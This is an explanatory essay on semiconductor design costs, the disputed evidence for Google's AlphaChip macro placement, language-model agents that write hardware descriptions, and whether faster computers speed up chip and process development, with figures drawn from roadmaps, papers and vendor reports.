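| 2001 | $15 million | $342 million | 23 | – |
| 2007 | $15.5 million | about $900 million | 58 | $39.5 million |
| 2009 | $15.7 million | about $1.8 billion | 115 | $45.3 million |
| 2011 | $25.7 million | about $7.7 billion | 300 | $39.8 million |

People in the industry often compare $40 million with $7.7 billion, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Avoiding A $7.7B Chip Design Cost* does. The two figures aren't comparable, because only the $40 million includes software. Without software, the 2011 figure is $25.7 million.

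The ratio of 300 also depends on an estimate of engineers' productivity. In 2007 the working group expected engineers to reach 1.2 million gates a year by 2009, 300 times the 4,000 gates of 1990. The formula divides by productivity, so an estimated 300-fold rise in productivity automatically makes the hypothetical cost 300 times as high. Any doubt about the productivity estimate therefore applies equally to the $7.7 billion figure.

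By 2011 many people doubted the design-cost figures. In Semico Research's *DAC 2011* (2011), the analyst Rich Wawrzyniak reported growing dissatisfaction with them at the industry's main design conference. Several people had told him that the figures came from one company and described one design. He accepted that the data were accurate for that design but not that they applied to the whole industry. The complaint is second-hand, and it may concern only some of the inputs, because the working group had named Gartner/Dataquest as the source of its productivity figures. Better data are scarce because few companies will reveal their design costs, which competitors could use to work out how low a company can set its prices.

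Gates per engineer is a questionable measure. Numetrics, a company that measured the productivity of design teams, found little correlation between a chip's transistor count and the effort spent designing it. Analogue circuits, which handle continuously varying signals, take far more work per transistor than digital ones, so many large digital chips need less effort than small analogue ones.

The working group also had a reason to publicise a large estimate. Kahng, who co-chaired the group, explains in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* that revenue and research funding for design software had stagnated, and that the group wanted to quantify the software's value. He describes advocating for design software as part of the group's work. This does not make the estimate wrong, but the people who chose its assumptions wanted readers to see the software as valuable.

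Even with perfect data, the $7.7 billion would not be a real saving, because nobody would have spent that much to design a chip for a portable consumer device. With 1990 methods and $25.7 million, a company could have designed about one three-hundredth of the circuit. It would have sold a much simpler chip, added more memory, or bought a standard processor and written software for it. The benefit of better design methods is the difference in value between those products and the ones companies actually sold, which the model does not estimate.

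### Verification, software and masks

Drawing the circuits is only part of the cost. By 2001, according to ITRS, verification engineers, who check the designs, outnumbered design engineers two to one on microprocessor projects. Software that did all the design engineers' work would therefore have cut their combined number by only a third.

The work of verifying a chip grows faster than the chip itself because parts can fail in combination. Ten blocks form 45 pairs, and 100 blocks form 4,950. Most pairs never communicate, but faults can also involve three or more blocks, or depend on the order of events. By 2009 the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors called verification a bottleneck that had "reached crisis proportions".

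Engineers can speed up testing by loading a chip's description into an emulator, a special machine that behaves like the unfinished chip and runs much faster than a simulation on an ordinary computer. At a conference held by Cadence, which sells emulators, engineers from Microsemi reported that combining simulation with emulation had made their tests up to 40 times as fast. Emulators also let programmers start work on a chip's software before the chip exists. One team had its basic Android software running 30 minutes after the first chips came back from the factory.

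Many chips are useless without software written for them, and by 2007 ITRS estimated that this software cost more than the hardware design, at $24 million against $15.5 million. Software's share of the total was 61 per cent in the 2007 edition, 65 per cent in 2009 and only 35 per cent in 2011. These differences probably reflect changes in the model's assumptions more than changes in the industry. Semico also concluded in 2011 that software had become the largest part of the cost of a complex chip, according to Design & Reuse's *Complex SoC Silicon and Software Design Costs Are Skyrocketing*.

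A set of masks for printing a chip and the equipment to test it cost about $1 million in 2001 and several million dollars by 2007, when design routinely cost tens of millions. But a fault found after manufacture usually means paying for new masks and waiting for new chips. That expense helps explain why companies assign so many people to verification.

### Estimates for recent chips

Engineers name each generation of manufacturing technology, or process node, after a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer nodes. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Chasing The Next Level Of Productivity*, which uses reports up to 2022 from the consultancy IBS, the estimated cost of designing a chip almost triples from the 7 nm node to the 5 nm node. At 3 nm and 2 nm, building and testing prototypes costs as much as the entire development of a 16 nm chip.

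If the number of transistors only doubled from 7 nm to 5 nm, as the roadmap assumed for each new generation, the design cost per transistor would have risen by almost half. That would reverse the trend in SEMATECH's table, where each transistor became cheaper to design. But these figures are one consultancy's estimates, and the article's author worked in the design software industry, which sells tools meant to reduce design costs.

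Cost estimates for a node may also describe its first and most ambitious chips. Evertiq reported that Semico expected the cost of an advanced chip at the 45 nm node to fall by 12.5 per cent a year as companies designed more of them. At that rate, the cost would halve in about five years. A single figure for a node is therefore a poor estimate of what a typical customer pays, especially once the node is no longer new.

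### How savings became complexity

Going by the roadmap's inputs, companies spent the savings from better tools on larger chips. In 1990 an engineer and tools cost about $281,000 a year and produced 4,000 gates, or $70 per gate. The reference chip cost about $5 per gate to design in 2001 and about 91 cents in 2007. Its total hardware design cost stayed at around $15 million between 2001 and 2007 because the number of gates rose from 3 million to 17 million. Companies wanted the larger design, although the 2001 one would have cost them less than $3 million at 2007 prices.

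Targets for the future followed the same pattern. In 2001 ITRS called for the output of each engineer on a ten-person team to rise almost a hundredfold by 2016, from 1.2 million transistors a year to 117 million. Over the same period, the time to design a new chip was to fall only from 12 months to 9.

Competition made this choice reasonable. Each new manufacturing generation offered about twice as many transistors in the same area, and a company that left them unused risked losing customers to one that did not. Taking longer over a design was also unattractive because computers were improving so quickly. The working group estimated that a week's delay was equivalent to losing about 1 per cent of performance, so a chip that arrived a year late would have to be about 68 per cent faster just to make up for the delay.

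Ron Collett, the chief executive of Numetrics, reported in *The rise and fall of productivity* (2010) that his company's measurements showed engineers becoming more productive in absolute terms but less productive relative to the complexity of their chips. He also noted that design teams had been growing steadily.

ITRS calculated that productivity had to more than double with each manufacturing generation to keep design costs from growing exponentially. Design software therefore had to improve quickly just to keep the next chip from costing more to design. But Kahng estimated that a published advance could take five to seven years to enter production use, and by then chips were several times larger than when the method was published.

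The benefits of larger chips also grew more slowly than the chips themselves. The working group cited a rule of thumb called the "Law of Observed Functionality", which holds that the number of transistors grows exponentially while the value to the user grows linearly. By this rule, ten doublings multiply the transistors by about 1,000 but add only ten equal steps of value. This suggests that much of the gain in design productivity went into complexity that customers valued only modestly.

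### Reusing blocks and sharing the cost

Reuse produced the largest single gain in the cost model. It is also a feedback loop, since a finished block from one chip becomes an input to the next. A company can reuse its own blocks or license them from others, much as programmers use libraries. By 2007 engineers were reusing blocks of more than a million gates, such as complete processor cores, and ITRS estimated that this had tripled productivity again. Anirudh Devgan, the head of Cadence, has credited reuse and standard cells with gains of about tenfold each.

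A reused block still has to work with the blocks around it. Semico found that the cost of integrating reused blocks was rising by 77 per cent a year, according to Design & Reuse's *SoC Silicon and Software Design Cost Analysis*. Integration and checking therefore used up some of the money saved on design. Reuse also limits what a chip can do, because a general-purpose block may be slower or larger than one made for the job.

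Chiplets let companies reuse finished silicon as well as designs. A chiplet is a small chip that manufacturers join to others in one package to work like a single large chip. A company can put the same chiplet in several products without designing it or paying for its masks again, and it can keep parts that gain little from a new process on an older, cheaper one. But engineers must then design the connections between the chiplets and manage their combined heat, both of which ITRS had listed as new sources of complexity by 2011.

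A high design cost matters less if a company can spread it over many sales. Semico calculated that a company had to sell about 6.5 million units of a $20 chip to break even at 28 nm and 9.2 million at 20 nm, an increase of 42 per cent. A phone maker might sell that many, but a maker of medical instruments probably would not. Companies with smaller markets can stay on older nodes, buy standard chips or handle more of their product's functions in software.

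This supports Kahng's prediction that advanced chips would become a business for companies that sell in large numbers. Even so, IBS expected most of the growth in new designs up to 2030 to come from 7 nm and newer processes. Semiconductor Engineering warned that the industry could not train enough engineers to meet that demand without another rise in productivity.

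## Can machine learning design chips?

Design software has long used rules written by people to search for good chip layouts. Since about 2020, researchers have trained neural networks to do part of this work, and more recently have used language models to write the description of the chip. Google has used a learned layout method in several generations of its AI chips, but independent tests have not shown that the method beats older software.

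### How AlphaChip places components

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) presented Google's method in *Nature*. Google later named the method AlphaChip.

A chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or an arithmetic unit. Each block in Google's tests contained millions of standard cells and up to a few hundred macros, which are large ready-made components such as memories. Software can treat a standard cell as a point, but a macro takes up so much room that its position restricts where everything else can go. AlphaChip places the macros and leaves the standard cells to conventional software.

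It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. Placement becomes a game with one move per macro. The program divides the surface into a grid, typically with about 30 rows and 30 columns, and takes the macros in order from largest to smallest. For each macro, a neural network gives every square a probability. The program rules out squares where the macro would overlap another or make the area too crowded, then picks one of the rest according to the probabilities. After the last macro, a conventional program treats the wires as springs that pull connected groups of standard cells together. Only then does the network receive its reward:

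reward = −(wire length + 0.01 × congestion + 0.01 × density)

The program estimates the wire length for each connection by adding the width and height of the smallest rectangle that contains all the components it joins. If the components are at (2, 1), (5, 3) and (4, 7), the rectangle is 3 wide and 6 high, so the estimate is 9. Congestion measures how many wires have to share the space in the most crowded tenth of the grid, and density measures how tightly the components are packed.

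Engineers want to know the finished chip's speed, power and area, but a commercial design tool can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one placement. Training requires tens of thousands of placements, and 10,000 evaluations at 72 hours each would take 82 years. Google's team therefore used a rough score that is very quick to calculate.

The reward comes only after the last move, so it does not directly show which of several hundred moves helped. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for learning little from each attempt, and favours inferring a reward from human experts' layouts.

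The neural network represents a circuit as components and the connections between them, and repeatedly combines the data on each component with data on its neighbours. Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained this part of the system to predict the reward for 10,000 finished placements. They then pre-trained the system on 20 blocks from Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). This took 48 hours on 20 graphics processors. For each new block, they trained the system for up to six more hours.

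Simulated annealing starts from scratch on every circuit, whereas AlphaChip should improve as it trains on more of them. In Google's tests, a pre-trained network scored better after 12 hours of training on a new block than a network without pre-training did after 24. Pre-training on 20 blocks also worked better than on 2 or 5. If these results hold generally, training on each generation of chips will help the network design the next.

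### Google's evidence

Mirhoseini and colleagues compared AlphaChip's layouts of five TPU blocks with those human designers had made for the previous generation of the chip. On average, AlphaChip's layouts had about 2 per cent less wire and used about 3 per cent less power. Power fell by 12 per cent in one block and rose by almost 2 per cent in another.

AlphaChip reportedly took under six hours, compared with months for people. Google's earlier figures were less dramatic. Tech Design Forum's *AI’s design speedups, with and without machine learning* reports 24 hours of processing against six to eight weeks of human work, and *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) puts the human time at several weeks.

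These times cover different work. The six hours exclude the 48 hours of pre-training, while the human time includes many rounds of waiting for a commercial tool to evaluate a layout. The human designers also supplied their own measurements, possibly from a slightly different version of that tool.

Google clearly found the layouts usable. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, Google used AlphaChip in three generations of TPU, and the program laid out a larger part of the chip each time. Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* reports that Google also used it for its general-purpose Axion processors. AlphaChip often curves components around one another to shorten the wires, and the human designers working on the fourth TPU adopted similar layouts.

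Kahng, who co-chaired the industry roadmap's design group, welcomed the method in an article that accompanied the *Nature* paper. According to Nature Asia, he wrote that Google's plans to use the layouts showed they were good enough for large-scale manufacturing. But production use cannot show whether another program would have done as well, and outsiders cannot test this because the TPU blocks are confidential.

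### The dispute over AlphaChip

The main disagreement is over simulated annealing, the method Intel used for the 386. In 2020 Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that annealing took 18 hours, compared with six for AlphaChip, and that its placements had 14 per cent more wire and 24 per cent more congestion. In 2022 another group at Google claimed that properly implemented annealing beat AlphaChip. Kahng and others at the University of California, San Diego, reached a similar conclusion in 2023.

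In *The False Dawn* (2023), Markov combined the results of both groups and concluded that AlphaChip was worse than human designers, annealing and commercial software. He also complained that most of the inputs needed to reproduce the *Nature* paper's results had been withheld.

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied that the San Diego group had not run the method as published. They said the group had left out pre-training, used too little computing power, possibly stopped training too early on some circuits, and tested on older manufacturing technologies than the TPU's. The objection about pre-training was particularly important because learning from earlier chips was supposed to be AlphaChip's advantage.

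The San Diego group then repeated its tests and published the results in a peer-reviewed journal. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, since extended) used a network that Google had pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks and released in 2024. The group also allowed twice the recommended number of training rounds and added tests at 7 nm.

The comparison used three public circuits, with 133, 220 and 324 macros, each in three manufacturing technologies. For every placement, the same commercial software placed the cells and drew all the wires, so the comparison is like for like and covers the finished layout instead of the approximate reward. The table shows two of the nine cases, both in a 7 nm technology. Lateness is the total time by which signals miss the clock tick.

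| Method | Wire, 133 macros | Lateness, 133 macros | Wire, 220 macros | Lateness, 220 macros | Hours, 220 macros |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 1.01 m | 105 ns | 8.88 m | 1,449 ns | 58 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.89 m | 141 ns | 7.27 m | 425 ns | 10 |
| Cadence's commercial program | 0.84 m | 146 ns | 6.10 m | 240 ns | 0.7 |
| Human experts | 1.18 m | 82 ns | 6.52 m | 357 ns | under 12 |

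On the smaller circuit, AlphaChip needed more wire than annealing but had less lateness. On the larger circuit, it did worse than all the other methods on both measures. Annealing needed less wire than AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases, though AlphaChip did better on lateness in most. Cadence's program needed the least wire of any method in eight. Human experts generally beat AlphaChip on the two larger circuits.

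AlphaChip also needed far more computing power. For one version of the 220-macro circuit, it used about 24 times as much as annealing and about 8,000 times as much as Cadence's program, counting one graphics processor as ten ordinary processors.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the one 7 nm circuit that Google has made public. AlphaChip scored better in their test than in Google's published run, which suggests that they were running it correctly. But annealing still produced a placement with 14 per cent less estimated wire, and Cadence's program produced one with 21 per cent less. Google's files lacked the data needed to complete the layout, so the test stopped once the cells were in place.

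AlphaChip's reward score was a poor guide to the final result. Cheng and colleagues compared the scores of 30 good AlphaChip placements of one circuit with measurements of the finished layouts. Of any two placements, the one with the better score had less wire about 70 per cent of the time, but it had less lateness only about 55 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Annealing used the same score in these tests, so the score's weakness does not explain why annealing did better than AlphaChip, but it may help explain the success of human designers and Cadence's program.

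The evidence on pre-training was mixed too. An untrained network found good placements for the 133-macro circuit about as quickly as a pre-trained one. But pre-training enabled AlphaChip to handle a 532-macro circuit on which training from scratch failed.

These tests are better evidence than Google's on how AlphaChip compares with other software, because anyone with the commercial tools can repeat them. They do not show how AlphaChip performs on TPU blocks or with any improvements Google has not published. Cheng and Kahng also have an interest in the outcome, since they helped write RePlAce, a program that the *Nature* paper ranked below AlphaChip. Google could settle much of the dispute by publishing results on standard circuits, but it did not supply any when the magazine Communications of the ACM asked.

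*Nature* put a warning on the paper in 2023 while it investigated, and Kahng retracted his favourable article. In 2024 the journal let the paper stand and published an addendum in which Google's team clarified the method. Google's team and Cheng and colleagues both stand by their claims. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by outsiders.

### Searching over settings and circuits

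A commercial chip design program has many settings, and engineers traditionally ran it repeatedly with different values. Synopsys's DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus automate these trials and use machine learning to choose which settings to try next. They don't change the underlying placement and routing programs, just as a search over GCC's optimisation settings doesn't change GCC.

Synopsys announced in 2023 that customers had used DSO.ai on 100 designs sent for manufacture. Cadence advertised up to ten times the productivity and up to 20 per cent better power, speed and area. These are the vendors' own figures, and Cadence's are best cases. Independent figures are hard to find, partly because software licences have restricted what researchers may publish. Cheng and colleagues needed Cadence's permission to release even the scripts that ran its tools.

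In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a forthcoming TPU. If a circuit adds two numbers that never exceed 100, for example, the sum always fits in 8 bits, and a ninth would waste gates. Engineers had already heavily optimised the circuit, and they checked that the new version still worked correctly. However, Google DeepMind acknowledged that conventional synthesis software also found the same saving at a later step. The change therefore probably did little to improve the finished chip.

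### Agents that write hardware descriptions

Hardware descriptions in languages such as Verilog are text, so language models can write them much as they write ordinary programs. AInauten's *AI Agent Designs a RISC-V CPU Core From Scratch* outlines the history. In 2020 researchers adapted GPT-2 to design fragments of circuits, and in 2023 others used GPT-4 to help design an 8-bit processor. By 2024 several models could design chips with basic functions, such as simulating dice rolls, but the designs often had faults.

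Newer systems are agents, in which the model can run tools and act on the results. An agent writes Verilog, simulates the circuit, reads the error messages, edits the Verilog and tries again. Suppose it writes a circuit that adds "price" and "tax" but gives "total" only 8 bits, enough for numbers up to 255. A test with 20 and 4 correctly gives 24, but a test with 200 and 100 gives 44 instead of 300, because the circuit drops the ninth bit, which is worth 256. The agent can then widen "total" and repeat the test. If no test produces a total above 255, the fault may reach the factory.

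The tests also need a source of correct answers. If the agent misunderstands the specification, it may make the same mistake in the circuit and in the tests. For processors that follow RISC-V, a free instruction standard, the agent can compare the circuit's results with those of Spike, an established simulator. Carlini's agents used GCC for the same purpose when they wrote a C compiler. A chip with new functions has no such reference, so people must write one or check the results themselves.

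The start-up Verkor.io claims to have automated all of chip design, from specification to layout. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* reports that Verkor.io's system, Design Conductor, produced a RISC-V processor called VerCore in 12 hours. The system used tens of billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Kundu's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* describes VerCore as a simple design that starts at most one instruction per clock tick and keeps instructions in order. Fast modern processors start several at once and reorder them.

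Tom's Hardware contrasts the 12 hours with the 18 to 36 months that companies usually need for a commercial chip. Commercial chips are generally far more complex and must work in a real factory's process, so the two times aren't directly comparable. VerCore's layout uses an academic model of a 7 nm process, and nobody has manufactured it, according to the unsigned blog Devtake. The blog adds that, by Verkor's own account, preparing the design for a factory would still take five to ten human experts.

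Chinese researchers did have an AI-designed processor manufactured, but they used an older approach without language-model agents. Their program worked out the circuit from examples of inputs and correct outputs. The Decoder's *Chinese researchers show CPU designed by AI* reports that this took five hours and that the chip ran the Linux operating system about as well as Intel's 80486SX from 1991. Its performance was therefore about three decades behind that of human designs.

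The researchers claimed an accuracy of 99.99999999999 per cent, or one error in ten trillion, according to 3DTested's *Chinese Researchers Used AI to Design RISC-V CPU in Under 5 Hours*. If that meant one error per ten trillion clock ticks, the chip would make a mistake about every nine hours at its top speed of 300 million ticks a second. Few customers would accept that, so even an almost correct processor needs a great deal of checking.

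### Companies that want to close the loop

Goldie and Mirhoseini have left Google and founded Ricursive Intelligence. At its launch, Ricursive Intelligence (2025) said that its AI models would design chips for training more capable models, and so on. By January 2026 investors valued the company at $4 billion. CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* pointed out that it then had no chip on the market and no public benchmark results.

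Ricursive optimises a whole chip at once instead of dividing it into dozens of blocks, according to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares para que la IA* (2026). Goldie argues that companies have to be very selective about which chips they design because each one takes six months to two years. If they could design a chip in a week, she says, custom chips would make sense for many more uses, such as space and augmented reality.

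Ricursive has also released Ripple-65B, a general-purpose version of the language model in its design platform. DonanımHaber's *Google'ın eski çip mimarları, sıfırdan çip tasarlayabilen yapay zekâ geliştirdi* reports that it scored 80.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, slightly ahead of an openly available American model almost eight times its size. Ricursive supplied the score, and the test covers general programming, so the result is weak evidence of the model's ability to design chips.

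Established companies are concentrating partly on verification. At a trade show in 2026, Cadence announced what it called the first fully autonomous AI design engineer (Electronic Specifier, *Industry’s first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer*, 2026). Nvidia's engineers already use billions of hours of computing a year to test their designs, and Cadence says each engineer will use its agents to run hundreds of simulations. This is a vendor's description of planned use, and no savings have been measured yet.

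OpenAI has used its own models to help design the AI chip it is developing with Broadcom. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said in October 2025 that the models had greatly reduced the area of some components. He said human experts could have found the same improvements, and often had them on their lists, but would have needed perhaps another month to get to them.

### How much of the design cycle is shorter?

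AlphaChip speeds up one step of chip design, the placement of macros. If a chip takes two years to develop and people spend eight weeks of that placing macros, cutting those eight weeks to an afternoon would shorten the project by about 8 per cent, or less if other work continued during those weeks. Mirhoseini and colleagues expected to save thousands of hours of human effort per TPU generation. An engineer works roughly 2,000 hours a year, so even 10,000 hours would be five engineer-years, and a large chip project can employ hundreds of people.

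Quick placement could bring a larger indirect benefit. Designers normally commit to a chip's overall organisation before they know how well its parts will fit together, because each trial layout takes so long. If they could lay out dozens of alternatives in a day, they could choose a better one. Mirhoseini and colleagues made this argument in 2021 but measured only the placement step.

Ricursive wants to speed up every step from synthesis to the final layout checks, according to Elektroniktidningen's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign*. Even if those steps took only a week, engineers would first have to specify the chip, choose its organisation, write the description and verify it. Language-model agents can now do some of the writing and testing, but people still make the main decisions. The factory then needs months to make the first chips.

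## How much does chip progress depend on faster computers?

Chip factories depend on computers as much as designers do. Software corrects the patterns that a factory prints, predicts how new transistors will behave, and helps trace the causes of faulty chips. Nobody could make a current processor without it. But faster computers would not necessarily make the next processor arrive sooner, and people who have considered the question disagree widely.

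### Correcting the printed pattern

A factory prints each layer of a chip by shining light through a mask onto silicon that has a light-sensitive coating. Many features are narrower than the wavelength of the light, which spreads out as it passes through the mask and blurs the pattern. Corners come out round, lines come out too short, and the width of a line depends on what is next to it.

Optical proximity correction changes the mask to cancel these errors. The software divides the edges of each shape into short segments, simulates what the mask would print, moves any segment that would print in the wrong place, and simulates again. Suppose a line should be 40 nanometres wide but would print at 34. Widening it by 6 nanometres on the mask might make it print at 42, because the change also affects the light from neighbouring shapes, so the software narrows it a little and simulates again.

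Inverse lithography starts from the pattern engineers want on the silicon and searches for the mask that prints it most accurately, even if that mask looks little like the circuit. The best masks often have curved shapes, while traditional ones have only horizontal and vertical edges.

A chip has billions of shapes, so these corrections require a huge amount of computing. *High Performance Computing for Silicon Design* (Nallapa, Austin and colleagues, 2009) reports that Intel divided the correction of each complex layer into 16,000 jobs. With newer processors, this work needed far fewer servers. In one Intel test, 30 servers with 2006 processors took almost 12 minutes to complete a set of corrections, and six servers with 2009 processors took about 10.

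The work has grown too. According to Nvidia (2024), the masks for one chip can take 30 million hours of processor time, or about a month on 40,000 processors. Nvidia's cuLitho software moves the calculation to graphics processors. In tests with the chip maker TSMC and the software company Synopsys, it was 45 times as fast for curved masks and nearly 60 times as fast for traditional ones. A further method doubled the speed by using an AI model to generate a nearly finished inverse mask, which conventional physics software then completed.

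Gains in production are smaller. Nvidia (2026) puts TSMC's gain at 20 to 50 per cent in cost effectiveness or turnaround time, for the same total cost of ownership. The two sets of figures probably measure different things. A graphics system that was 45 times as fast but cost 35 times as much to own would do only about 29 per cent more work per dollar. Both sets of figures come from Nvidia, which sells the processors.

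### Simulation and fault-finding in the factory

Engineers must choose materials, temperatures and times for the thousands of steps in a new manufacturing process. Simulation lets them reject many options before running test wafers through the factory. A process simulator calculates the structure that a series of steps would produce, such as how far added atoms spread through the silicon during heating. A device simulator then calculates how much current would flow through that structure at each voltage.

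If three settings have five possible values each, there are 125 combinations. Engineers might simulate them all and make wafers for only the best five. This saves wafers but does little to shorten the trial, because a factory can process 125 wafers side by side. To save much time, simulation has to reduce the number of successive trials. If each trial takes three months and good predictions reduce four successive trials to two, the engineers save six months. The two remaining trials still take three months each, however fast the computer is.

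Nvidia reports that Jeff Wu, who directs this kind of simulation at TSMC, expects faster computing to speed up process development. Nvidia also says its software runs TSMC's chemistry simulations for new materials 50 times as fast on average. Neither claim shows how much sooner a process will be ready.

Once production starts, the factory has to find out why some chips fail. If each of 1,000 steps ruined one chip in 1,000, only 37 per cent would survive. TSMC uses machine learning to analyse hundreds of thousands of process parameters and reduce variation between wafers, and image recognition to classify defects a few nanometres across. Intel, which monitors equipment as well as chips, reports that vibration sensors in its assembly and test factories prevented five blower failures (Intel, 2025).

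### Computers from 1998 and 2018

The best-known attempt to measure the strength of this loop is a thought experiment in Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, which applies to Intel the windfall test from his story about bonds. Yudkowsky asks how much later the next generation of chips would arrive if Intel's engineers could use only computers of the kind available in 1998. He then asks how much sooner it would arrive if they had computers from 2018, sealed in boxes so that the engineers could use them but not learn how they worked.

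Yudkowsky took 18 months as the normal doubling time and guessed that it would be 19 months with the 1998 computers and 17 with the 2018 ones. He thought 1.8 months would be a badly wrong estimate for the 2018 computers. As far as he knew, neither the speed nor the price of computing was the engineers' bottleneck, and Intel probably spent little on computers compared with salaries and factories. He argued that with 1998 hardware, Intel could link many slow machines together and still spend an insignificant share of its income on them. He said that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be an exception, and he invited people at Intel to correct him.

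Jed Harris replied in the comments that progress was probably close to proportional to computing power. He said he had worked at Intel, including two years in process engineering, where he ran an AI laboratory.

One of his examples was the search for a chip's slowest signal paths, which limit its speed. With more realistic simulations, designers need smaller safety margins. When another reader suggested that Intel could simply shrink an old design once a new process became available, Harris pointed out that the physics changes with size, so different paths may become the slowest and engineers have to simulate the chip again.

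Harris's other example was a colleague who had found a way to watch a working chip through an electron microscope, using the effect of the chip's electric charges on the microscope's beam. The colleague wrote much of the control software in Lisp and used the system to find the source of serious manufacturing problems that nobody had been able to diagnose. Harris argued that progress often depends on how quickly people can try out new software tools like this, and that faster computers let them use programs that are easy to change but inefficient.

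When Yudkowsky asked for a number, Harris estimated that the speed of chip design would scale closely with computing power, so computers from ten years in the future would make design cycles hundreds of times faster. As support, he noted that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. He was less sure about manufacturing, because he had never been a process designer and knew that the work required many physical experiments that faster computers would not speed up. He therefore assumed, "very conservatively", that computing power had no effect on process development.

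### Two different questions

Harris and Yudkowsky were partly estimating different things, so their answers seem to contradict each other. Harris pointed out that the manufacturing process limits the number of transistors on a chip. If computers do not speed up process development, the number of transistors will keep doubling at the old rate, however fast the design software runs. On his conservative assumption, Moore's law in the strict sense would change even less than Yudkowsky guessed.

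The chips themselves could still improve. Harris doubted that Intel would design hundreds of times as many ordinary chips. He expected it to try much more radical designs that got more out of the same transistors. At the time, only about a tenth of a chip's transistors changed state in any clock tick. Yudkowsky was using "Moore's law" loosely to mean a group of exponential trends in computing.

Harris's assumption about manufacturing was probably too conservative. Many changes to a process require the factory to recalculate its masks, and Nvidia says this creates bottlenecks in process development. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA cuLitho Computational Lithography Platform is Moving to Production at TSMC* also describes the calculation as a traditional bottleneck for new process nodes. Faster computers should shorten the calculation, but not the physical trials.

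The 1998 and 2018 questions also test different claims, since chip makers might need good computers and still not progress faster with better ones. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows to about 100 times its original level in ten years. The table applies that factor to an 18-month cycle, assuming that engineers keep working in the same way and that human work and computer runs do not overlap.

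| Months spent waiting for computers | Cycle with computers 100 times faster | Cycle with computers 100 times slower |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 17.0 months | 117 months |
| 6 | 12.1 months | 612 months |
| 17 | 1.2 months | 1,701 months |

If engineers spend only one month waiting for their computers, much faster computers would save them less than a month. They still can't do without the computers they have, because much slower ones would add more than eight years.

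Yudkowsky's guess of 17 months fits a cycle with one month of waiting. His guess of 19 is right only if Intel could make up for almost all of the lost speed by buying more machines and changing its methods. That would have been harder than he thought. Nallapa and colleagues reported a few months later that Intel had 65,000 servers for chip design, and that one server with its latest processors could replace up to 13 single-core servers in simulation work. At that ratio, Intel would need 845,000 single-core servers to match 65,000 of the latest ones. Intel was still selling single-core server processors in 2004 and 2005, and machines from 1998 were slower than those, so it would need even more of them.

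Harris's estimate requires the opposite extreme, a cycle in which human work takes almost no time. Harris held the number of designers constant, but they still need time to think, discuss and interpret results, and faster computers do little to shorten that time.

The steady length of design cycles does not settle how much chip progress depends on faster computers either. *The Curve of Capability* argues that each generation of computers takes twice as much computing power as the last to design in the same time. If so, doubling computer speed only keeps the next chip on schedule. Progress then needs faster computers to continue, but they do not speed it up. Larger teams and reused blocks also helped designers handle the extra complexity, so computing power alone does not explain why design cycles stayed steady.

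Another objection to the thought experiment is that it gives the new computers only to Intel. Tim Tyler's claim that Moore's law was already recursive had prompted the thought experiment. He replied that Intel's chips have only minor direct effects on its own productivity, but also help the people who write its software and make other equipment it uses. Intel could therefore speed up more if everyone had faster computers than if only Intel did.

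### What Intel's figures suggest

Yudkowsky was right that computers cost relatively little. Intel's total IT spending in 2024 was about 2.1 per cent of revenue, or about $10,200 per employee. Achuthan's *Optimizing Electronic Design Automation (EDA) Cost* puts Intel's spending on design software licences at about $4 for every $1 spent on servers. Even if all the IT money went on design servers and the licences were an extra cost at that ratio, the total would be only 10.5 per cent of revenue.

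A cheap input can still hold up a project, so the low cost of computing does not prove that it is unimportant. But Intel would have a strong reason to double its servers if that would bring its processors out much sooner. Since it did not, more machines of the available kind probably would not have helped enough to justify the cost, including the extra licences. The sealed computers from 2018 would have much faster individual processors, which no one could buy in 2008.

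The difference between more processors and faster ones matters for some jobs. Intel (2024) timed several on servers from different generations.

| Job | Older server, 32 cores | 2023 server, 32 cores | 2023 server, 64 cores |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulate the circuit description | 70 minutes | 59 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Check a large layout against factory rules | 230 minutes | 161 minutes | 96 minutes |
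| Analyse signal timing | 206 minutes | 160 minutes | 153 minutes |
| Analyse power and noise | 457 minutes | 310 minutes | 307 minutes |

Doubling the number of cores cut the time for simulation and layout checks by about 40 per cent, which supports Yudkowsky's idea of linking many machines. It made almost no difference to the timing and power analyses, as Harris would have expected. If a project needed 100 power analyses, each dependent on the previous one, they would take about three weeks. But most jobs can run in parallel, and Intel's engineers run more than 273 million a week.

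By 2008 the speed of individual processors had nearly stopped rising, so Yudkowsky asked Harris whether Moore's law would slow down. Harris thought Intel could mostly keep up by dividing its programs among many cores. Another reader found it implausible that parallel software would improve at just the right rate to keep Moore's law on course. Intel's largest standard server processors went from one core in 2004 and 2005 to 60 in 2023, and transistor counts continued to double about every two years. The rate of chip progress therefore did not depend on the speed of a single processor, though it may have depended on total computing power, which kept growing.

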